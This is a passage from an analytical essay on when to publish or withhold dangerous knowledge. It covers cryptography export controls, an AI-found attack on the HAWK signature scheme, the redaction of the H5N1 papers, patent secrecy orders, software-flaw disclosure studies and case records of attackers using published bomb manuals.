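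American law treated encryption as a munition. The rules also covered technical data, and officials applied them to academic talks at open meetings inside the United States, reasoning that speaking to an audience that included a foreigner counted as an export (National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996)). In the 1990s American companies could generally sell only products with weakened encryption abroad. The export versions of early web browsers used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher used spare computing time at a few institutions to try possible keys, and broke one in eight days.

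The controls were also hard to apply consistently. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but not of a disk containing the source code printed in it. Supporters of the encryption program PGP later exported its code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers. The government moved most civilian encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies sell products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review.

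Foreign governments with their own cryptographers probably lost least from the export controls. Ordinary customers abroad got weak protection, and American companies had to maintain two versions of a product or lose sales. The controls also put Americans, whom they were meant to protect, at risk years later. Browsers and servers kept supporting the weak export settings for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force some modern connections to fall back on them. Around 1981, a contractor had warned in a report for the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, that a narrow view of national security could leave civilian communications vulnerable.

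The controls may have let the NSA read foreign messages for several extra years, and a few of those messages may have mattered a great deal. But any record of such a success is classified, as with nuclear secrecy, so the public evidence shows the harms of the controls far better than the benefits.

### Why cryptographers publish their designs

Cryptographers had an objection to secrecy that nuclear physicists did not. Since the nineteenth century they have followed a rule associated with the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Someone will eventually learn the design by taking a copy of the product apart, and replacing the design in every copy can take years, whereas a user can replace a stolen key in seconds. Publishing the design first lets friendly experts look for mistakes while they are easy to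 fix.

A recent example is HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was one of nine candidates in the third round of a public competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic, an AI company, reports in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Anthropic told the designers in June and published on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal.

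Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that doubling the key size would in theory restore the lost security, but HAWK's whole appeal was its efficiency. Nobody was using HAWK, so the attack harmed no one, and the competition had worked as intended.

It is less clear how long the weakness would have stayed hidden if Anthropic had kept the attack secret. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, counted three or four earlier attacks that had come very close, and a human reached similar results later the same week. That suggests secrecy would not have delayed discovery for long, although news of the successful attack may have helped that person by showing that there was a weakness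 to find. The person directing the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. If spending $100,000 can make up for that lack of expertise, a hostile group could soon find such a flaw too.

The attack on HAWK was an easy case for open publication because nobody was using HAWK yet. Even so, Anthropic gave HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners advance notice. A similar attack on a system that banks already use would help criminals until everyone had replaced the system, and Anthropic says researchers still need to decide how to handle such a discovery. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, has the opposite worry about the episode, that access is too restricted. He compares today's closed American AI models to the government's efforts in the 1990s to control the spread of cryptography, and wants defenders to have powerful open models.

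Openness works well in cryptography because designers can usually repair or abandon a flawed system. People cannot replace their immune systems, so this argument applies to viruses only where publication leads to a vaccine, a drug or earlier detection.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, produced lab-made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Until then, scientists had been unsure whether the virus could spread that way among mammals.

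Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any security review. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. His paper went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The American government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both.

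The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December it unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as a request and promised to find a way to give the missing parts to people who needed them. The board called its advice unprecedented in the life sciences, according to official statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In 2005 the board had quickly supported publishing work that recreated the 1918 flu virus (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye 2014, *Restricted Science*).

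In January 2012 the researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which eventually lasted a year, and the journals delayed publishing the papers. In February WHO brought together 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They agreed that redacting the two papers was not viable.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The attempt at redaction delayed them by roughly five to six months.

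### Why redaction failed

The plan required a way to give the details to legitimate users, and none existed. Many of those users worked in public health laboratories in the countries where H5N1 infected birds and people. Somebody would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, send them the material securely and make sure that hundreds of people kept it confidential. Board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths* that no agency was willing to do this. In 1940 Gregory Breit's committee had managed something similar for papers on nuclear fission, but it dealt with a small group of physicists, mostly in one country.

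Export law made it harder to share research across borders. American rules generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly. Details removed from a paper could lose that exemption, so sending them to a foreign laboratory might require a licence. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence even to send his revised manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April.

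Some of the information had also already spread. Fouchier had described the work in public, and journal staff, referees and officials had seen the manuscripts. The WHO group thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details because neither team had used novel methods. This is a good argument about other virologists but a weaker one about less skilled people, whom the cuts might have seriously hindered.

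Redaction could also have damaged surveillance. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, countries with outbreaks had agreed to share virus samples in return for a share of the benefits. Those countries would have had reason to feel cheated if American officials then decided who could read research based on such samples.

### What the dissenters said

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives a different main reason for the majority's change of mind. The revised papers no longer seemed "immediately enabling" to the majority, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority also thought the data could help health officials judge which natural strains were dangerous.

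The six dissenters concluded from the same data that Fouchier's virus was as lethal as the original strain, and that his paper would directly help someone misuse the research in the near future. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve along other paths and watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. In their view, existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

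The board's minority made a strong point about surveillance, since a warning helps only if someone can act on it. The practical failure of redaction doesn't refute their case either. It is a reason to build a channel for sharing redacted details before the next dangerous paper, as both sides of the board asked. Even the majority would have opposed publishing information that let someone build a virus both highly lethal and transmissible.

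The board reassessed the danger and the practicality of redaction at the same meeting, so we can't tell from its vote which mattered more. Berns emphasises the practical problem, while the danger is more prominent in the published findings. No one is known to have used the papers in an attack since, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because attempts to start a pandemic are rare and the papers might become more useful as laboratory techniques get cheaper.

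### Deciding before the experiment

Lewis and colleagues argue from such disputes that the right way to handle a discovery depends on who might use it and what they could already do, so discoveries shouldn't each be placed on a scale from openness to secrecy. Most biological findings can help both a doctor and an attacker, and many add little to what is already public.

Lewis and colleagues discuss a 2001 Australian paper on mousepox. Researchers trying to control mouse populations had altered the virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox. Some critics said the paper should never have been published, and others said the experiment was unnecessary because its result was predictable. Defenders replied that publication warned other laboratories against making the same mistake and encouraged work on smallpox drugs. These claims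 are hard to weigh against each other because the paper could have helped both drug developers and attackers. Lewis and colleagues suggest that researchers ask, before starting work, which form of disclosure would put attackers at the greatest relative disadvantage. They also suggest requiring a stronger case for publication where the worst outcome is a global catastrophe.

American policy moved in that direction after 2012. A 2013 health department framework required officials to review certain H5N1 experiments before funding them. Epstein notes that one condition for approval was that the researchers expected to share the results widely. Officials were to reject an experiment they considered too dangerous, rather than fund it and hide the findings. But this policy and its successors up to 2024 covered only government-funded research.

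*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, proposes a procedure for deciding what information to release. Under this procedure, a project leader fills in a short form before submitting a proposal and a second one early in the project, then repeats both at the end. Reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse from one to five. The two scores together place the project in one of four risk groups, and the responses range from unrestricted publication to withholding methods or, rarely, stopping the work. An independent body checks the judgments.

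Under the procedure, the H5N1 question would have come up before anyone presented the work in Malta. But the procedure relies heavily on researchers to report their own risks, and nobody has good data on the probability of misuse, so two careful reviewers could put the same project in different groups. RAND staff tried the questions in a table-top exercise and on RAND projects. Such trials can test whether people can use the forms, but not whether the forms prevent harm.

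### Preprints

Journal review matters less now that biologists often post papers online before any journal sees them. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for warning signs in 52,713 papers posted on the preprint server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for dangerous organisms, techniques and policy terms picked out 2,361. An AI model then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent three times, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. It flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

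The 23% figure applies only to papers that the keyword search had selected. If the other 1,361 were similar, the model would have flagged about 550 in total, or roughly 1% of the original 52,713. The scores also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1, which produced the 232 flags, gave these papers an average score of 1.16, while a second model gave them 0.19. GPT-4.1's own repeated scores did not meet the usual standard for reliable agreement on any of the 17 criteria.

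A flag is weak evidence of danger, since an abstract can mention a worrying subject without giving usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues did not examine the full papers, where such instructions would be, and they acknowledge that they did not measure misuse or what an attacker could do with the material. Still, their screening suggests that a server could, with little effort, narrow thousands of papers to a number that experts could read. The experts would need the authority to delay a paper, and an author who objected could post it elsewhere.

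### Managed access to biological data and tools

Some biosecurity researchers now want to restrict data that nobody has collected yet. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2026, argues that removing existing pathogen data from the internet would probably fail and would hurt public health work. But most of the data for training future biological AI models does not exist yet, so funders and laboratories could set access rules before producing it. Vetted researchers could use the riskiest datasets, and most other datasets would stay open. These rules would go further than leaving dangerous material out of one model's training, because they would also stop outsiders from training their own models on the data.

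NTI has proposed similar tiers for the biological models themselves. This would avoid two of the problems that defeated redaction in 2012, because the sensitive material would not already be circulating and the channel for sharing it would exist before anyone needed it. A very large dataset is also harder to reconstruct from a conference talk than a missing methods section is.

Someone still has to decide whether a laboratory in Jakarta or Lagos qualifies, and one careless or dishonest user can permanently leak a dataset. How much to restrict is also unclear. If models can learn dangerous skills from data on harmless organisms, rules limited to human pathogens will not be enough, but broader rules would burden far more researchers. Yassif calls this an open question. NTI was still defining its risk tiers for models and planning a platform to demonstrate managed access.

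## Statistical studies of patent secrecy and software-flaw disclosure

The access rules that NTI proposes for biological data are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Governments have kept inventions secret for much longer, and software companies have argued for decades about when to reveal flaws in their products. Researchers have enough records of both to make statistical comparisons.

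### Secrecy orders

An inventor who gets a patent receives a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. Under a secrecy order, like the one the computer scientist George Davida received in 1978, the patent office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to tell anyone about the invention. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 now governs American orders, which last one year, though the government can renew them for as long as it thinks necessary. Unlike ordinary classification, an order can cover an invention that the government neither owns nor paid for.

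Such orders are rare in peacetime. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports 1,171 among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. New orders rose from 45 in the 2020 fiscal year to 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 orders were in effect. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether officials choose well, because the government had not released the criteria then in use when the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reviewed the programme.

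### The wartime programme

In July 1940, before the United States entered the war, Congress let the patent office keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. Examiners passed sensitive applications to staff from four wartime agencies, and a recommendation from any one agency was enough for a secrecy order. One reviewer wrote that he asked whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information.

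The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, the orders covered 45% of those in cryptography, 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber. The office then cancelled nearly all of them at once, effective 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

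Gross identified 8,475 of these applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret for longer. His comparison group was other patents from the same years, including 13,131 that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open.

To test whether the secrecy worked, he looked for words that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war. He tracked how often they appeared in the text of non-secret patents and in books Google has scanned. Just under 100 of the 1,143 new words came from secret patents. Use of these words grew no faster before 1945 than use of new words from other patents, but it jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. In the books, words from patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such jump, so a general post-war interest in military technology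 is a poor explanation for it.

The main weakness of this result is that other wartime controls ended at about the same time, including much of the classification of the government's own research. The jump is therefore good evidence that wartime secrecy as a whole kept ideas out of print, but weaker evidence that the patent orders did so. The test also could not detect spying, because stolen secrets can spread without being published. A German engineer who had read a stolen application would not have used its vocabulary in an American patent, and the Manhattan Project's secrets reached Moscow without appearing in any book.

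### What wartime secrecy did to later invention

Gross measured later invention mainly by citations, since a patent lists the earlier patents it is closely related to. Simply comparing secret patents with others would have made secrecy seem to help invention, because reviewers chose important work to keep secret. Those patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year.

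He therefore compared patents kept secret for a long time with those kept secret briefly. Because nearly all the orders ended together, an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Among firms and inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than secret patents filed in 1940, after allowing for the difference between open patents from the same years. The gap was largest in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Inventors eventually returned to these ideas, but a generation of improvements seems to be missing.

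This comparison would be misleading if reviewers had become more selective during the war, because the later secret patents would then have been better. If anything, reviewers seem to have become less selective, since they imposed secrecy on about 25% of the applications they considered in 1941 and 40% in 1945. A bigger weakness is that Gross found no effect when he analyzed all the patents together, and none among government contractors. His explanation is that contractors could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. That is reasonable, but an effect that appears in only part of a sample should be treated with some caution.

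The orders also seem to have driven some firms out of the affected fields. Gross looked at firms that had patented in a field before the war and received at least one order there. The estimates imply that a firm whose wartime applications in the field all became secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–1950 than a firm that had hardly any kept secret. The difference lasted until at least 1960 and was much larger for small firms. Some of these firms may have lost interest because military demand collapsed in 1945, but contractors, who were most involved in war research, showed no such fall. Firms may also have kept inventing but stopped filing patents.

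Gross's evidence on commercial use came from one company, the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. He searched its product catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that reviewers had never considered appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The delay could have reduced Du Pont's sales without depriving its customers of much, since other products may have done the same job.

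### Orders since the 1980s

Wartime economies are unusual, so a study of more recent secrecy orders is a useful check. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under a secrecy order the government later lifted.

Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so the researchers counted citations to the older patents that each secret invention built on. If an improvement to a 1980 antenna is kept secret, later inventors have less to work with, and the 1980 patent should attract fewer citations than a similar patent whose improvement was published normally. The researchers matched older patents with and without a secret successor by technology class, filing year and whether the owner was American, and required each pair to have had exactly the same number of citations before the secrecy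 order began. For orders lasting more than three years, this left 505 patents with a secret successor and 1,244 without one.

The patents with a secret successor received 1.35 fewer citations while the order lasted. De Rassenfosse and colleagues call this a fall of about 40%, relative to the whole-sample average of 3.31. The fall is 36% relative to the comparison group's average of 3.72, and 29% in a statistical model better suited to counts. When they counted patents with similar text instead of citations, the fall was about a quarter. They found no catch-up in the five years after publication.

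They also ran a placebo test on orders that lasted less than a year. American patents then stayed unpublished until the office granted them, which usually took about two years, so these short orders should have made no difference. Over the longer period, which included the five years after publication, they found no significant effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a 40% fall in citations. The test was much less informative for the secrecy period alone, because there were so few citations.

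The main threat to this result is that a secrecy order might scare other firms away from filing patents on their own inventions, in which case citations would fall more than invention did. De Rassenfosse and colleagues can't observe inventions that nobody filed. But citations also fell where firms had less reason to worry, among companies that did no research for the Defense Department and in technology classes that had received no secrecy orders. Their sample also leaves out inventions still under secrecy orders, which probably include the most sensitive ones.

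The fall in citations is a drawback of secrecy but also a sign that it worked, because secrecy that keeps information from American firms should also keep it from foreign ones. Neither study measured what foreign governments learned, though, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues excluded foreign citations from their counts. The closest evidence comes from their American sample, where citations fell clearly among inventors more than 500 kilometres away but not detectably among closer ones, who may have learned through conversation and shared contacts. A foreign laboratory without such contacts might depend even more on published documents, unless it obtained the information by spying.

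By the main estimate, more than half of the expected follow-on work still appeared. With a stricter method of matching patents, the fall was 50% during the secrecy period and 55% by five years after it, so nearly half still appeared. Other people were evidently working on related problems without the secret invention, and a determined rival could have done the same.

### Three ways to disclose a software flaw

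Software allows a more direct test than patents do, because researchers can count attacks.

A software flaw endangers a computer from the time someone works out how to use it to break in until the owner installs the vendor's repair, or patch. Under full disclosure, the person who finds a flaw publishes the details immediately, whether or not a patch exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes when the patch is ready or a deadline passes. Delayed disclosure means withholding the details for longer, for example until most users have installed the patch.

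Supporters of full disclosure argue that vendors neglect flaws the public hasn't heard of. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) cites earlier work by two of the three researchers and others, which concluded that early disclosure made vendors release patches sooner. Vendors were quicker still when the disclosure came from CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security incidents. But people who find flaws may disclose the most serious ones soonest, and vendors would hurry to fix those anyway.

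### Counting attacks before and after disclosure

Arora and colleagues start from a simple model of an attacker who picks computers at random. If the attacker launches k attacks, a share n of computers have the flaw, and a share θ of those have the patch, then

expected successful attacks = k × n × (1 − θ)

An attacker will attack only if the gain from successful attacks covers the cost of getting and using a working tool. Publishing a flaw tells more attackers about it and makes tools cheaper, which should increase attacks, but it also lets users protect themselves, which should make attacks less profitable. Releasing a patch has the same two effects, because attackers can study the patch to learn what it repairs. We can't tell from theory which effect is larger.

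The study used 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users that exist only to record attacks. It followed 328 randomly chosen flaws through nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were secret at first and became public during the study. The table shows three estimates from these data, in attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a published flaw |
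|---|---|---|
| Difference between simple averages | −0.10 | −0.38 |
| Period-to-period changes in each group | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 |

Some of the estimates are positive and others are negative. The simple averages mix different kinds of flaws and are the least trustworthy. The figure of 0.74 comes almost entirely from the first three of its eight comparisons, and the average over the last four is slightly below zero. Arora and colleagues rely most on another model, which accounts for the time since publication and patching. In that model, attacks jump when a flaw becomes public and then slowly decline, and releasing a patch for a flaw that is already public reduces them.

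Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few heavily attacked flaws could easily produce these disagreements. Honeypots also record mostly indiscriminate attacks and miss intruders who target one company, and the study did not measure damage. A simpler measure, the time from publication to first attack, may be more useful. It averaged 40 days for flaws without a patch and 16 days for flaws with one. This fits the idea that attackers learn from patches where to look, though vendors may also have patched the most attractive flaws first.

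Data from real computers give a better view of attacks on secret flaws. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras searched records of files downloaded on 11 million machines and found 18 flaws that malicious programs had exploited before the flaws became public. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days before it on average, according to eWEEK. Lemos, in *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds*, quotes the finding that attacks increased up to 100,000-fold after disclosure.

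The two findings support opposite sides of the argument. For most of a year, secrecy left victims with no warning while a few attackers used the flaw freely. Once the flaw was public, many more attackers joined in. The factor of 100,000 is the top of the range and probably inflated, because security companies recognise an attack more easily once they know the flaw, so their records are more likely to miss earlier attacks. There was also no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, and a flaw may become public because attacks on it are growing.

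Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares flaws published through full disclosure with flaws whose finders disclosed them in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, made attacks spread faster and exposed a larger share of the target systems to them. Attackers also gave up earlier, and the total number of attacks did not change.

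If that is right, limited disclosure mainly gives users time to install a patch, and its value depends on how many do. The main doubt is again about selection. Someone who publishes every detail of a flaw at once may have chosen one that is easy to exploit, or may have lost patience with a vendor who ignored the problem. Either would make full disclosure look more dangerous than it is.

All of these results are dated. The 16- and 40-day averages are for 2003, when many users had to find and install patches themselves. Automatic updates have since made defenders faster, and AI models that can write working attacks have made attackers faster too. The studies are better evidence about how disclosure works than about how many days a defender has today.

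### Swire's model

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) argues that two contradictory sayings about secrecy are each right under certain conditions: the programmers' "there is no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships." Disclosure is worthwhile when it helps defenders more than attackers, so one has to estimate both effects.

Disclosure helps attackers more when secrecy would otherwise have worked well. Swire considers five factors: how effective the hidden defence is against a first attack, the number of attacks, how much an attacker learns from each one, how easily attackers share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. Hiding a guard post may work well against an enemy who gets one attempt, but a flaw in popular software is much harder to hide because thousands of attackers can experiment on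 their own copies. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, highlights his discussion of surveillance, where people under observation learn little from each encounter and secrecy helps the observer a great deal.

Swire ranks these factors only as high or low, so his model can't be used to calculate when disclosure starts to do more good than harm. The formula from Arora and colleagues allows a rough calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 10 attempts a day while a flaw is secret, that half of all computers have the flaw, and that publication triples the attempts. One such flaw is in a web browser that updates itself, and a week after publication 90% of the affected copies are patched. Another is in a factory controller that nobody can patch, and a week after publication owners have disconnected 10% of the affected machines.

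| Successful attacks per day | Flaw kept secret | First week after publication | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 5 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Controller that nobody can patch | 5 | 15 | 13.5 |

In both cases publication causes 70 extra successful attacks in the first week. For the browser, it then prevents 3.5 attacks a day, which offsets the extra attacks after another 20 days. Publication is therefore worthwhile if attackers would otherwise have used the secret flaw for more than about four weeks. The flaws that Bilge and Dumitras found had lasted far longer. Coordinated disclosure does better still, because users can begin installing the patch before the details come out. For the controller, publication never offsets the extra attacks.

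A flaw in a controller should still sometimes be published. If most attackers already know about it, publication might raise the number of attempts by only 5%, and disconnecting 10% of the machines would more than compensate. Publication may also persuade factories to buy safer controllers. But it is hard to find out what attackers know. Swire claimed that computer security is not fundamentally different from physical security. The security specialist Dave Aitel objected that people notice a stolen chair but may not know that someone has hacked them. Defenders who can't detect attacks may keep a flaw secret long after secrecy has stopped protecting anyone.

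### Giving defenders a more capable model first

The AI company Anthropic faced a similar decision over Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and later used against HAWK. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the model had by itself found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a tool as capable. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes this as a differential access programme limited to a few major technology companies.

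The case for a head start depends on how far ahead Claude Mythos Preview was. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps, though other models were also improving quickly. Sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a catastrophe. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into working attacks, and about seven months ahead of the trend.

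They were less sure about finding flaws, which is what the defenders in Glasswing most needed. The number of reported flaws rose sharply after the programme began, but so did spending on the search. With the same budget, an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Nobody tested this, and there is no way to observe what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

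Such a lead might last roughly seven months if other developers keep to the trend. Anthropic itself shortened the period of restricted access. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. From then on, protection depended on both those safeguards and who had access.

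Glasswing restricted a capability rather than a fact. A published flaw can't be withdrawn, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse customers, watch for misuse or shut the model down. That control ends if someone steals the model or another developer releases one as good. The model also finds many flaws, and each one still requires a decision about whom to tell and when. Each patch may show attackers what to look for in machines that don't have it yet. An early start for defenders therefore helps most with software that updates itself, and much less with hospital equipment or factory controllers that may run for years without a patch.

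## What attackers did with published instructions: case records and interviews

A program that exploits a software flaw works for anyone who runs it, but someone with instructions for a bomb or a poison still has to get the materials, make the weapon, and avoid injury and arrest. Case records and interviews give some idea of which of these difficulties stopped people, and how often a lack of information did.

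### The 1997 Justice Department report

Hours after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted directions on the Internet for building the same kind of bomb. The Senate voted to ban the distribution of such material for criminal purposes, but Congress as a whole only ordered a study. The US Department of Justice (1997) reported that anyone who wanted instructions could easily get them. A quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications devoted to the subject, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. Ordinary technical books, such as a 1918 guide to clearing rocks from farmland, could be just as useful.

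The department also collected cases that linked attackers to published material. In the clearest one, a bomber in Topeka, Kansas, admitted copying his devices from a *Reader's Digest* article about the murder of a federal judge. Three people in Oklahoma followed a manual to make explosives for an attack on a civil rights or Jewish organisation. Members of a tax-protest group in Minnesota learned to make a poison from a mail-order pamphlet. The FBI arrested both groups before they could attack.

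In many other cases, police simply found a manual among a suspect's belongings. The department called this strong circumstantial evidence that he had used it, which may be right, but it doesn't show that he needed it. When instructions are in every library, most bombers will own some, including those who could have managed without them.

Where instructions are scarce, case records instead understate how much information matters. Suppose 100 people want to build a bomb, 10 already know how, and the other 90 give up because they can't find out. The police will have files on at most 10 people, none of whom lacked information. Anyone who read only those files would conclude that information hardly matters, even though the lack of it stopped 90 of the 100.

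The department's figures are also inconclusive. Between 1985 and June 1996, federal agents recovered instructions from the Internet in their investigations of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings, out of many thousands of bombings in those years. Bombings rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department admitted it had no data on how much of the rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions. The Internet can't explain much of it, because few Americans were online before 1994.

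In August 1996, two boys aged 11 and 14 in Massachusetts badly burned themselves while following instructions from the Internet. Without the instructions, they might not have had the accident. They resemble a reader in a suicidal crisis more than a terrorist, because a curious child who doesn't find a recipe quickly will probably do something else. Preventing such accidents is a benefit of restriction, though not the one legislators had in mind.

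### The law that followed

Congress passed a law in 1999, after debates over three Congresses, partly about free speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, the law makes it a crime to teach people how to build or use a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, or to pass on instructions for doing so, if the offender intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence or knows that a recipient intends to.

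This closed some gaps that the Justice Department had described. A conspiracy conviction required proof that the defendant had agreed to the crime, and the general law on aiding a crime applied only if somebody went on to commit it.

But the new law didn't remove the books from libraries. It generally doesn't cover a publisher who sells a manual to strangers without knowing their plans or sharing their intent. The law punishes people for helping a criminal but does little to make instructions harder to find, so we can't use the number of bombings after 1999 to judge whether restricting public information works.

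### Manuals and practice

Some militants expected a great deal from manuals. *The Internet A Virtual Training Camp* (Stenersen, 2008) describes how the jihadist strategist Abu Mus'ab al-Suri urged followers in 2005 to use manuals from the Internet to bring training into every house.

*Beyond the Internet* (Kenney, 2010) argues that manuals were a poor substitute for a training camp. It distinguishes technical knowledge, which people can write down as steps, from practical, or tacit, knowledge. Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials. His *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) concludes that terrorists had learned mostly from hands-on training by other terrorists.

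*Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), a summary for the US National Institute of Justice, contrasts two British plots. The men behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 included medical doctors, who could read a manual. The four men who killed 52 people in London in 2005 had less education, but two of them had trained in Pakistan. The Madrid bombers of 2004 got their explosives through a former miner they knew from the drug trade, a contact they could not have got from a manual.

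Practising also makes people easier for the police to detect. Explosions are loud, and chemicals leave smells, stains and rubbish that neighbours notice. Kenney found that some trainers therefore let students fire a weapon or set off a bomb only on the last day of a course, so the students learned less. The police can make a published manual less useful, without removing it, by watching for people who practise.

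Kenney's interviews are better evidence about organised militants than about loners. People with access to a training camp had less reason to rely on the Internet. Successful bombers had trained, but that doesn't prove the training was necessary.

In July 2011, the year after Kenney's article, Anders Breivik, a Norwegian with no scientific training, killed eight people in Oslo with a bomb he had made using information from the Internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, summarises an analysis of Breivik's notes by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND. Breivik had to choose between methods, work around practical problems and repeatedly find out why something had failed, and he picked up the practical skill as he went along. His case supports Kenney's view that written steps aren't enough, but it also shows that a persistent person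 can learn the rest without a teacher.

Breivik probably couldn't have built his bomb without the published information. He might still have committed mass murder, because on the day of the bombing he also killed 69 people in a shooting at a youth camp.

### Tacit knowledge in state programmes

Government weapons programmes have also struggled to turn documents into weapons, despite having far more money and staff than Breivik had. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for this in a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, based largely on interviews with designers at American weapons laboratories. The designers worked with imperfect computer programs, so they needed judgment to decide when to trust a prediction. They had developed that judgment over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing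 the results of real tests.

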